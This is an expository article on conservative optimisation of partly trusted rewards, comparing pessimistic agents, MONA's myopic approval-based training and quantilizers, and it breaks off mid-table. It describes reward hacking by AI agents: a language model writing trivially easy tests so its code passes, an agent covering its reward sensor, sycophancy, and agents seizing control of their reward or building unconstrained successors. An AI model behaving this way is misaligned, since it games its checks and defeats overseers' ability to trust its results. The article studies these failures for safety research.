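# Conservative optimisation of partly trusted rewards, compared with myopic and approval-based training

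## What does it mean to optimise a reward that is only partly trusted?

Conservative optimisation is a family of methods in reinforcement learning (RL) that avoid fully maximising a reward because it is uncertain or untrusted. RL trains an AI system, called the agent, by giving its behaviour a numerical score, the reward, and adjusting the behaviour to raise that score. This works well when the score measures what the designers want, as in a board game, where the rules settle who has won. Scores for driving, writing code or answering questions usually leave out something the designers want, and an agent that maximises such a score can behave in ways they would reject.

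A conservative method uses the imperfect reward but limits how strongly it optimises it. Another approach trains the agent myopically, so that each action is optimised only for its immediate reward, and leaves judgements about the future to an overseer. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind design of this kind, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. David Lindner, one of its developers, suggested in an interview with podcast host Filan (2025) that the two approaches might work in combination.

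### Policies, rewards and returns

A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each situation, or state, it gives the probability of each available action. After every action the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. RL researchers usually add up the rewards of a run with a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The discounted return is

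G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later adds about 0.35 to the return. The value of a policy, in the standard notation that Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set out, is the return it achieves on average. Ordinary RL looks for the policy with the highest value.

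The return sums rewards over time, so an action gets credit for later rewards as well as its own. This is how an RL agent learns to plan. A chess program, for example, learns to sacrifice a piece for a stronger position ten moves later. But an action also gets this credit when its only use is to make a later reward falsely high.

### True, observed and proxy reward

The true reward measures what the designers want, but the agent cannot observe it directly. The observed reward is the number the agent receives, which may be wrong in some situations. A proxy reward is a reward function that designers use in place of the true one because they cannot write down or measure what they want. The terms "observed reward" and "proxy reward" overlap a good deal, and Skalse and colleagues treat the contrast between corrupted and uncorrupted reward as exactly analogous to that between proxy and true reward.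 Researchers tend to use "observed reward" when discussing faulty sensors or tampering, and "proxy reward" when the objective itself was a poor choice.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of each. In a boat-racing game, an agent earned a high observed reward by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. In a hypothetical example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

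Proxies may be hand-written or learned. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute, and a designer might reasonably use average speed as a proxy, because under typical human driving higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Their definition requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits, such as a model of ordinary human driving. This excludes a reward function that reverses the sign of the true reward, which would produce terrible behaviour but was never a reasonable proxy.

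A partly trusted reward is a good guide over some range of behaviour, but optimisation may take the agent outside that range.

### Reward hacking, in one step and in several

Reward hacking means getting a high observed or proxy reward through behaviour that the designers would not want. Formal definitions differ in strictness. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies one way while the true reward ranks them the other way. In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms. Suppose that each clean room is truly worth 1 but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the true rewards are 1 and 2. A proxy that counted the attic and the bedroom would not be hackable, because the robot has only eight cleaning plans and the two rewards rank no pair of them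 in opposite orders. But Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant.

This is a severe standard, since it counts any possible reversal, however unlikely training is to find it. Laidlaw and colleagues instead say that reward hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved. Under this definition a collapse in true reward counts as hacking, but a mediocre result may not. Skalse and colleagues describe such collapses in earlier experiments, where the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then dropped suddenly while the proxy kept rising. The early rise makes restraint worth considering, since moderate optimisation would be no use if the harm began immediately.

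Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking by the number of steps it needs. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. Sycophancy is a familiar example, in which a chatbot says what the user likes to hear and the user rates the answer highly. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that earns a high return only by combining two or more steps. A step here ends with a reward, or with a response from the environment that the agent can react to, so its length depends partly on how the designers set up the task.

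One of their experiments shows the multi-step kind clearly. A language model first writes tests for a programming problem, then writes the program, which is scored on how many of those tests it passes. Ordinary RL taught the model to write tests that were correct but far too easy. Lindner, talking to Filan, gives the example of a test with an empty list as input and zero as the expected output, followed by a program that always returns zero. The test is legitimate, but the program would fail a proper set of tests, so it scores well only because the model wrote the easy test first.

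Lindner expects multi-step hacking to be more severe in future systems and harder to fix, partly because ten steps leave room for many more tricks than one. A long run can also take the agent into states that people do not understand, where they rely on the numerical reward because their own judgement no longer helps. Farquhar and colleagues add that early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones, as the easy tests did. They make what they call a pragmatic argument that overseers can often detect and prevent single-step hacking more easily. They do not claim that it is harmless.

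### Three doubts that are easy to confuse

A designer who distrusts a reward may have any of several worries, and a remedy for one can leave another untouched.

One worry is that an agent may not know what reward an untried action will bring. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) points out that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice, and that if the environment changes over time, an action that was safe before may not be safe now. The reward signal may be sound in such a case, but the agent lacks evidence about the action. It can settle the question only by trying the action or watching someone else try it, and some actions are disastrous the first time. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent addresses this doubt by picking the policy with the best worst case over a set of plausible world-models.

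A different worry is that the reward the agent receives may not be the true one, even when the agent has all the experience it could use. The boat has been round the lagoon many times, and its forecast of the points available there is accurate. Everitt and colleagues contrast this problem with ordinary noise, which most RL methods can cope with because random errors average out over many trials. A corrupt reward may err in the same direction every time, and then more data of the same kind only make the agent more certain of the wrong answer. The error may also be large. Everitt and colleagues consider assuming that observed and true reward never differ by more than a fixed margin, but they drop the assumption because all of their examples violate it. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise find that realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states.

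Several conservative methods aim to reduce this second kind of error by limiting how far the agent may pursue a suspiciously good score. Quantilizers sample from the best-scoring fraction of a base distribution of actions instead of taking the single best. Other methods penalise the agent for departing from a reference policy, a known way of behaving. MONA instead removes the training incentive to set up a false score in advance, but it does not protect against hacks that can be completed in a single step.

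A learned reward model may also be inaccurate. When people cannot write a reward down, they often train a model to predict their judgements, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of fine-tuning chatbots. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, separates two sources of error in such models. Their predictions are uncertain for cases unlike those in their training data, and the people who supplied that data were inconsistent. A designer can measure both, because separately trained models tend to give different predictions for unfamiliar cases, and repeated human ratings of an ambiguous case vary. A training method can then reduce the reward where the predictions or ratings vary widely, which is a form of pessimism.

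The weak point is inferring actual error from measured uncertainty. Singha assumes that the expected gap between proxy and true reward stays below some function that rises with the uncertainty. This is useful only if the function is small where the uncertainty is small, which may fail with sycophancy. If raters consistently prefer flattering answers, their ratings will agree and so will the models trained on them, so the measured uncertainty will be low even though the reward is wrong.

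In practice the doubts can arise together, because a reward model that has never seen a certain kind of output lacks data about it and may also score it badly wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues nevertheless distinguish sharply between their problem, a misspecified reward function, and the gaps in the data that affect offline RL, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try things out. Cohen and Hutter try to extend pessimism from gaps in the data to misspecified rewards, in an informal appendix on agents that seize control of their own reward. They suggest that a cautious agent would give weight to the possibility that reward really tracks its operators' satisfaction, in which case seizing control would earn little. They offer this as motivation and say that they have not settled the matter.

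### The available responses

Conservative optimisation uses the same reward signal but optimises it less strongly. Myopic optimisation trains each action on its immediate reward alone, so training never favours an action for the falsely high reward it makes possible later. Approval-based training adds an overseer's judgement of the action's future usefulness to the immediate reward, so the agent can still learn to act for later benefit when the overseer recognises that benefit.

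MONA combines myopic and approval-based training. Lindner is interested in replacing its strict myopia with conservative optimisation, while still getting foresight from elsewhere. In Filan's interview, he says the central difficulty with conservative methods is making agents safe without stopping them from planning ahead at all.

### A two-step example

An invented example lets us compare these designs on the same numbers. An agent has a two-step job, and a sensor scores the result at the end. In the first step, the agent can prepare properly, cover the sensor, or take a small immediate gain. Preparing earns nothing in the first step but leads to sound work worth 0.7 in the second. Covering the sensor also earns nothing in the first step, but in the second the agent hands in worthless work and the covered sensor scores it 1.0. The small gain is worth 0.2 in the first step and leaves nothing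 to earn in the second. The first-step rewards are accurate for all three choices, so observed and true reward can differ only in the second step.

| First action | Immediate reward | Later observed reward | Later true reward | Total observed | Total true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare properly | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cover the sensor | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Take the small gain | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

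Ordinary RL maximises the total observed reward. Without discounting, that total is 0.7 for preparing, 1.0 for covering the sensor and 0.2 for the small gain, so the agent covers the sensor and earns a true reward of 0, less than either alternative would have brought. Discounting hardly helps, because it shrinks the later rewards to 0.7γ for preparing and γ for covering, so covering still beats preparing at every γ above zero and the small gain at every γ above 0.2.

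This is multi-step reward hacking in the sense of Farquhar and colleagues. Covering the sensor earns nothing by itself, and neither does worthless work in front of a clear sensor. The agent correctly predicts that a covered sensor will report 1.0. Caution about unfamiliar actions might hold the agent back if it had never covered the sensor. After a thousand trials, the action would be familiar and the observed reward would still be 1.0, so that kind of caution would no longer restrain the agent.

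## How does an agent that plans for the worst case behave?

An agent that is wary of unfamiliar actions still needs a rule for when it has enough evidence to take one. Cohen and Hutter use Bayesian reasoning to build such a rule for their pessimistic agent, which can also hand a decision to a trusted helper. No computer could run the agent in its general form, but Cohen and Hutter can prove theorems about it.

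### World-models and the uncertainty set

A world-model is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far and the action the agent takes now. Because a model can depend on the whole history, the agent need not assume that situations repeat or that the environment stays the same. The agent starts with a countable, possibly infinite, collection of world-models and gives each one a weight, the probability that it is the true model. After every step, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the updated weights are called the posterior.

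A number β (beta) between 0 and 1 sets the degree of pessimism. The agent ranks its models from heaviest to lightest and goes down the list until their total weight exceeds β. These models form its uncertainty set. It then looks for the policy with the best worst case over the set:

choose π to maximise min V(π, ν), with the minimum taken over all ν in the uncertainty set

Here π (pi) is a policy, ν (nu) is a world-model, and V(π, ν) is the value the policy would have if the model were true, scaled to between 0 and 1. The minimum is the policy's pessimistic value.

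When β is close to 0, the set holds only the most probable model and the agent plans as if that model were true, while a β close to 1 lets in far-fetched models too. The agent takes the worst case over the models in the set, but within each model it still averages over chance, so a model that predicts a fair coin flip between 0 and 1 gives a value of 0.5.

### An example with three models

Suppose that the agent has three world-models and must choose once between a novel action and a familiar one. The models predict these payoffs:

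| World-model | Weight | Novel action | Familiar action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.08 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.02 | 1 | 0.7 |

An agent that maximised expected value would weight each prediction by its probability. The novel action's expected value would be 0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.92, which is higher than 0.7, so the agent would choose that action.

The pessimistic agent's choice depends on β. At β = 0.95, model A's weight is too low on its own, so the agent adds model B, bringing the total weight to 0.98. The worst case is then 0 for the novel action and 0.7 for the familiar one, so the agent takes the familiar action. At β = 0.85, model A is enough by itself, so the novel action's worst case is 1 and the agent takes it. Once model B is in the set, its prediction determines the choice, whether its weight is 8 per cent or 40 per cent.

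All three models predict 0.7 for the familiar action, so repeating it never changes their weights or resolves the doubt about model B. An agent with β = 0.95 could repeat it forever without learning that the novel action was fine, unless somebody else tried the novel action.

### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter therefore give the agent a mentor, a human or a known-safe policy that can choose an action for it. The agent also keeps a weighted collection of mentor-models, which are guesses about how the mentor behaves, and updates it whenever the mentor acts. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the value of behaving like that mentor in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a randomly drawn positive number. It also defers whenever its pessimistic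 value is 0, which means that every available policy has a worst case of zero reward.

In the three-model example with β = 0.95, suppose the agent is sure its mentor would take the novel action, and the noise is uniform between 0 and 2. The agent draws model A or C with probability 0.92, and the mentor's value is then 1, which is 0.3 above the pessimistic value of 0.7. The noise is below 0.3 with probability 0.15, so the agent defers with probability 0.92 × 0.15, or about 14 per cent. If the mentor takes the novel action and the reward is 1, the agent rules out model B, and model A's weight rises to about 0.98. From then on the agent takes the novel action itself.

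The comparison favours the mentor while the agent is uncertain, because the agent estimates the mentor's value from one sampled model and its own value from the worst model in the set. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who summarised Cohen and Hutter for the Alignment Newsletter, identified this as the key insight. Designers usually train a separate detector to notice unusual situations and trigger a safe fallback. Here the agent's pessimism replaces the detector, because it lowers the agent's estimate of how well it will do in new situations and so makes it more likely to defer.

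### Catching up with the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove two results about performance, assuming that the true environment is among the agent's world-models, the mentor's real policy is among its mentor-models, and real rewards always stay above some fixed positive amount. First, with probability 1, the value of the agent's pessimistic policy eventually approaches or exceeds that of the mentor's policy. Second, the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero.

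A world-model either comes to predict as well as the truth or loses its weight, so the models in the uncertainty set end up matching the truth about whatever behaviour the agent keeps observing. If the mentor kept outscoring the agent by some fixed margin, the agent would keep sampling models that showed this advantage and would keep deferring. It would therefore observe the rewards of the mentor's behaviour over one step, two steps and longer stretches. Its models would come to predict those rewards, and the max-min rule would then adopt the better behaviour. Any remaining advantage would have to lie further and further in the future, where discounting shrinks it towards zero. Once the mentor's advantage has gone, the random noise almost always exceeds it, which gives the deferral result.

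Neither result gives a rate of convergence. According to Shah's summary, the agent queries its mentor finitely many times, but the theorem shows only that the probability of a query tends to zero. If that probability fell as 1/t, for instance, the queries would never stop.

The performance guarantee also has a gap. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) classes it with guarantees that judge an agent only from wherever its earlier errors have left it. An agent that has driven into a ditch matches its mentor on this measure if the mentor could do no better from the ditch. In Cohen and Hutter's work, protection against such errors has to come from the safety theorem.

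The agent does more than imitate its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The pessimistic agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. For realistic tasks, Cohen and Hutter have only an informal argument. They hesitantly suggest that people very often fail to exploit patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, given the evidence people have. A 99 per cent pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns.

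### Respecting precedent

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. An event here is any condition on the history up to and including the latest action, such as "the agent has just pressed the red button". Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's collection includes every world-model within some limit on computing time and memory, and that a program can recognise the event within a related limit. The theorem then states that, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 1, the agent never causes the event for the first time, so if it ever happens, the mentor caused it first. Designers need only an upper bound on how hard the event is to compute, and do not have to be able to define it or recognise it when it occurs.

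The proof uses a hypothetical twin of the true environment that behaves identically until the event happens and gives zero reward forever after. Until then, both predict every observation equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. If β is high enough, the twin always belongs to the uncertainty set. Any policy that would cause the event at once then has a worst case of zero, so the agent must prefer another policy or, if every policy has a worst case of zero, defer.

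How high β must be depends on the twin's weight. If w is the prior weight of the true model and c is the fixed ratio between the twin's weight and the truth's, the probability that the agent ever breaks the precedent is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Suppose that w is 0.01 and the twin has a thousandth of that weight. β must be at least 0.9999999 to hold the risk to 1 per cent. A more complicated event generally has a more complicated twin with a smaller weight, so β must be even closer to 1. Cohen and Hutter answer that designers can raise w by letting the mentor act for a long time first and starting the agent from the resulting posterior. But even with w close to 1, β would have to be 0.99999 in this example.

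The theorem covers only events that an action causes immediately. Taking an action that will probably lead to disaster next year is itself such an event, but recognising it may take far more computation than recognising the disaster. The protection also ends once the mentor has set a precedent.

### The reward remains the goal

The agent in this design is uncertain about what will happen, including what reward it will receive, but it treats that reward as its goal. Each world-model predicts the observed reward, and the agent maximises the lowest of those predictions. The calculation doesn't compare the observed reward with what the designers wanted, so a false reading counts as much as an accurate one, provided that the models in the set predict it.

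The three-model example can represent the earlier case of the agent that can cover its sensor. The novel action is covering the sensor, which gives a false reading of 1.0, and the familiar one is proper preparation, which gives an accurate reading of 0.7. At β = 0.95 the agent prepares properly because model B wrongly predicts a low reading after the sensor is covered. If the mentor once covers the sensor, perhaps while cleaning it, and the reading goes up, model B drops out and the agent will then cover the sensor whenever it can. It avoided tampering only because tampering was unprecedented, and it would have avoided an equally unprecedented improvement for the same reason.

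Cohen and Hutter argue informally that pessimism also gives some further protection against an agent seizing control of its own reward. An ordinary Bayesian agent would have a reason to seize control as an experiment, to test a model that ties reward to the operators' satisfaction. A pessimistic agent already judges the seizure by that model, so it has no use for the experiment. In a forum post, Cohen guesses that this would require a much lower β than a strong guarantee against a catastrophe would. But the argument holds only if the satisfaction model is plausible enough to enter the agent's set of models, and this protection too would end after one successful act of tampering.

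### Costs and limits

The main limit is computation. To find its posterior, the agent has to run every model in an enormous collection, and to plan, it has to search for the policy with the best worst case. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm for an approximate version but say it is tractable only with very simple models. They hope that better shortcuts for Bayesian reasoning will carry over to pessimistic agents. In the post on the design, Cohen suggests training an adversary to look for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan turn out badly. He says such approximations might ruin the safety results.

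The proofs assume that one of the agent's world-models is true. Cohen and Hutter reply that this assumption is harmless if the agent's collection includes every world-model a program could simulate. This answer makes the computing problem worse, because the collections that make the assumption safest are ones no machine can handle.

A more practical worry is that an agent with a safe β might do nothing useful. Cohen concedes that he does not know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident in it. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act and is less likely to surpass its mentor. Shah goes further, saying that such an agent may end up always deferring. He thinks people underrate how much risk would disappear if AI systems avoided extreme actions in new situations. But he doubts that any method that ignores what people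 value can be both safe enough to rule out all catastrophes and useful enough to replace other techniques. He has the same doubt about impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing its surroundings.

Experiments with an older kind of pessimism give some reason for concern. In 1994 Matthias Heger proposed a worst-case version of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q of the return from each action in each state. Heger's version lets an estimate move only downwards:

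new Q(s, a) = the smaller of old Q(s, a) and r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. One unlucky outcome lowers the estimate for good, however many good outcomes follow. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that Chris Gaskett tested this method in 2003 in a simulated cliff world with random outcomes and found it extremely pessimistic. Cohen and Hutter sum up his finding as extreme pessimism doing more harm than good.

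Gaskett's result does not transfer directly, because Heger's method assumes the worst chance outcomes, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent averages over chance outcomes and assumes the worst model in its uncertainty set. This difference is less reassuring as β approaches 1, because a rich enough collection contains a model in which almost any new action ends in ruin, and more such models enter the set as β rises. Gaskett's own remedy was a milder pessimism, which assumes that the worst action will be taken at each future step only with some probability.

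### Asking for help in later work

Cohen and Hutter's agent is one of a broader group of methods in which a learner can turn to a teacher. García and Fernández distinguish methods where the learner asks for advice from methods where the teacher steps in unprompted. Cohen and Hutter see a danger in relying on a teacher to step in. A person may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even though they would never have followed it themselves, whereas a mentor who is asked to act needs only to act safely.

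Plaut and colleagues study how an agent could use such help to avoid any irreparable error. They use a two-action problem to show why the agent needs help. One action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance, so no learner can guarantee a good result by itself.

Their solution assumes local generalisation, meaning that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is probably about as safe in a similar one. For instance, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray likely carries much the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot. The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's choices. At each step, it takes the predicted action if it has seen the mentor take that action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor.

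Plaut and colleagues prove that the average reward the agent loses per step, compared with a mentor who started in the same place, shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help also shrinks towards zero. Because the agent and the mentor start in the same place, if the agent drives into a ditch, all the reward it misses there counts as loss. The algorithm uses only the mentor's answers and never the reward, so a false reward cannot mislead it. But nothing in its training pushes it to do better than the mentor, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent can do better than its mentor.

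The agent may also need to ask for help often. If a situation takes n numbers to describe, the bound on queries over T steps grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Without constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 queries when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. A realistic description of a situation would need far more than ten numbers.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor to ask and can either follow a baseline policy or abstain by doing nothing. If the inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, caution about unfamiliar inputs is enough to keep the average loss shrinking. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to explore, and Plaut proves that no method can keep the average loss shrinking. Abstaining also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is not true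 of a car in moving traffic.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) simplify the original design. They drop the uncertainty set and let the agent maximise expected value over all its models. The agent is pessimistic because its models allow a reward of −L, where L is a large number, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose.

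The effect shows up in the three-model example if model B predicts −L for the novel action instead of 0. The novel action's expected value is then 0.92 − 0.08L, which falls below the familiar action's 0.7 once L exceeds 2.75, so plain averaging rejects it. If the best expected value available drops to −1 or lower, the agent hands control to a mentor for that step. It also hands over at random moments, less and less often, to learn from what its mentors do. In the long run, the Golden Handcuffs agent maximises freely at almost all times, unlike a 2024 design by Cohen and co-authors that keeps an agent close to an imitated policy.

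Ebtekar and Cohen improve on the 2020 theorems. Their agent can have several mentors and learns to do about as well as the best of them, and they prove a rate for this learning. The safety result no longer depends on how complicated the environment is, and it holds with certainty. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event, and L is at least 2 to the power K + C for a constant C, then the optimising part of the agent never causes the event before a mentor does.

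That condition makes complicated events harder to guard against. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L that the theorem requires, which in turn doubles Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on how often the agent hands over for safety. The random handovers become less frequent only slowly. With a discount factor of 0.9, the schedule in their theorem still gives mentors nearly a fifth of the steps around the millionth step, and about 3 per cent around the billionth.

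The exact agent is uncomputable, and Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments are needed to show whether any setting of L gives an acceptable balance of safety and performance. They acknowledge that the agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so the rule that blocks disasters may also block results that require more skill than any mentor has. They also worry that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. The safety theorem covers this only if a short enough program can recognise when the agent is building one. Otherwise, a mentor who later takes over the original agent may be unable to stop its successor.

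## When is restraint safer than maximising expected reward?

An agent whose beliefs are right does best on average by maximising expected true reward. In the three-model example, the pessimistic agent turned down a novel action with an expected value of 0.92 and took a familiar one worth 0.7. If its weights are accurate, a maximiser would get a total reward of about 92 over a hundred unrelated choices like this, and the pessimist would get 70. The pessimist avoids about eight novel actions that would give no reward, but the expected value of 0.92 already accounts for those failures.

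Restraint can therefore raise the average outcome only if the agent's beliefs or the reward it maximises is wrong. It may also be worth a lower average if the designers care more about avoiding bad outcomes than the average reflects.

### A robot that ignores the second-best guess

Some behaviour that looks like reckless optimisation is the best an uncertain agent can do. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made this point in 2019 with the example of a robot on a row of three squares. Each turn, the robot can move one square or stay put. One candidate for the true reward function gives a reward of 1 for every turn on the left square, and the other gives 1 for every turn on the right square. The robot assigns the first candidate a probability of 50.1 per cent and the second 49.9 per cent, and cannot learn more. The policy with the highest expected reward is to go left and stay there for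 ever, even though the other candidate is almost as likely.

The robot earns less by splitting its time between the two ends, although that looks more sensible. Over 101 turns, not counting the walk to its first square, staying on the left has an expected reward of 50.6. Spending 50 turns at each end earns 50 whichever candidate is true, because the robot loses one turn crossing the centre. Armstrong adds that even someone who knew that the right-hand reward was the true one would approve of the robot's rule of staying at the likelier end, provided that they did not know which candidate its evidence would favour. As far as that person knew, the robot would have an even chance of choosing the correct end, so the rule would earn 50.5 on average, which is still more than 50.

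Under the max-min rule, the robot would split its time, because its worst case is then 50 instead of 0. A designer might well want this guarantee as insurance, since it lowers expected reward by only 0.6.

### When backing a likely proxy is a mistake

Armstrong's robot is in an unusually favourable position because its two candidate rewards conflict completely and are equally easy to satisfy, and one of them is the true reward. Armstrong describes what changes when these conditions fail.

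An agent can go wrong by maximising reward under only its most probable candidate instead of the average over all of them. Suppose that the robot can also reach a square that gives 0.7 reward per turn under the first candidate and 0.5 under the second. Its expected reward there is about 0.60 per turn, compared with 0.50 on the left, so an agent that averages will choose this compromise, while one that considers only the most probable candidate will miss it. Such compromises also make errors less harmful, since they give some reward under every candidate. Errors are more harmful when an option is good under one candidate and bad under another. If a square gives 1.5 under the first candidate and −0.1 under the second, the averaging robot goes there, and it does harm if the second candidate is right.

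The scale of the candidate rewards also matters. If two candidates are equally likely but the agent can push one to 1,000 with the effort that brings the other to 10, the average depends almost entirely on the first. Armstrong suspects that true human preferences are often the harder ones to satisfy. Rescaling the candidates removes most of this problem, but each standard method introduces a small distortion.

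Another condition is diminishing returns. If each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the last, the robot does best by going back and forth between the two ends forever. Armstrong thinks this explains much of the unease about single-minded optimisers. A reward function that simply adds friendship and fun would give the same score to the present world and to one with twice the friendship and no fun, but people don't consider the two equal.

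The most serious failure occurs when the true reward has too little probability or is missing from the candidates. Designers tend to write simple proxies, and learning methods often favour simple explanations, so a complicated true reward starts at a disadvantage. Averaging cannot correct for a missing candidate. Armstrong considers giving the true reward enough probability the hardest condition to guarantee. If all the conditions hold, he sees little reason to fear a maximiser.

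The robot also cannot investigate. An agent that could ask its designers which square they preferred would usually do much better by asking than by settling on the current favourite.

### A model of corrupt reward

To study an agent that cannot ask, Everitt and colleagues build a model in which the observed reward may be wrong in some states. It starts from an ordinary RL problem with a finite number of states and rewards between 0 and 1. Each state s has a true reward R(s), and a corruption function C turns it into the observed reward:

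O(s) = C(s, R(s))

When the house robot is in the shower, the corruption function C turns every true reward into 1. In a state where the sensor works properly, C leaves the reward unchanged. The agent sees the observed reward O(s) when it visits state s, and knows only that its environment belongs to a given class.

Regret measures an agent's performance by how much true reward it misses compared with the best policy for someone who knew the environment. Worst-case regret is the agent's largest regret across all the environments under consideration. It ignores how probable each environment is, so it does not depend on the agent's beliefs being right.

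Their first result is a no-free-lunch theorem. If the class allows every true reward function and every corruption function, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum regret that any policy could suffer.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. Every true reward R(s) becomes 1 − R(s) there, and the corruption function undoes that change before applying C. The agent observes the same rewards in both environments, so it acts the same way in both. A step that truly earns 0.8 in one environment earns 0.2 in the other, and over t steps the agent's true rewards from the two environments add up to t.

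Let G be the agent's total true reward in the original environment, M the highest total any policy could earn there and m the lowest. In the mirror image the agent earns t − G, and the best policy earns t − m. The two regrets are

original: M − G

mirror image: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The regrets in the two environments add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing the environment with the largest gap between M and m gives the theorem. If policies can earn rewards from 10 to 90, every agent has a regret of at least 40 in one of the two environments, and the worst possible agent has a regret of 80.

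The theorem applies to cautious agents too, so restraint has no advantage unless designers can assume something about where the reward errors are. A robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead does well if the shower reward is false. But in another environment the shower reward is correct and the cake reward is false, and the robot can't tell from its observations which environment it is in.

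### A few corrupt states can ruin a maximiser

Everitt and colleagues then add assumptions that make the problem much easier. Designers may have made some states safe, such as those inside the laboratory, and at most k of the n remaining risky states are corrupt. The agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state. High rewards are also common. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 0.5, at least a tenth have at least 0.9, and so on.

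One kind of agent maximises expected observed reward, as ordinary RL does. Another treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected true reward according to its beliefs, so it avoids states that it thinks are probably corrupt. Both can suffer an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, close to the worst possible.

The second agent's failure is more surprising. Suppose there are 100 risky states with rewards spaced evenly from 0.01 to 1, and at most two are corrupt. The agent explores them all, then goes to the state its beliefs favour and stays there. The class contains another environment with the same observed rewards, in which the favoured state is truly worth 0.01 and the state that looked worst is truly worth 1. Only those two states are corrupt, so this environment is within the limit. The agent cannot tell when it is in this environment, where it earns 0.01 per step although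 1 was available, so its average regret is 0.99.

If the agent's beliefs are right, such an unlucky environment is rare and maximising still gives the best average result. The theorem shows how much the agent can lose if those beliefs are wrong, even when only two states in a hundred are corrupt. An agent that could check one state's reward from another might find the error, but this one sees only the reward of its current state.

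The practical disagreement is about how often maximising reward would lead an agent to a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues argue that this is not rare in real cases, because the corrupt states in their examples were exactly the ones the agent preferred. A maximiser chooses a state with a false reading of 1.0 because the reading is high, and it is more likely to find such a state when it has more states to choose from. They accept that restraint would achieve nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random, since an agent would then rarely pick one.

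### Quantilizers

Since a maximiser always chooses the same action, one remedy is to make the choice partly random. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer for this purpose. It needs a base distribution, which gives each action a probability p(a), such as the probability that a person would take it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, likens the resulting agent to a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

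A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and goes down the list until their base probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to its base probability. An action in the selected group therefore has probability

P(a) = p(a)/q

and any action below the group has probability 0. An action on the boundary gets whatever probability remains. When q is 1, the agent simply imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

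In the sensor example, suppose the base distribution describes human workers, who take the small gain 50 per cent of the time, prepare properly 49.9 per cent of the time and cover the sensor 0.1 per cent of the time. The quantilizer ranks these plans by their total observed reward, which is 0.2 for taking the small gain, 0.7 for preparing properly and 1.0 for covering the sensor.

| q | Covers the sensor | Prepares properly | Takes the small gain | Expected true reward |
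|---|---|---|---|---|
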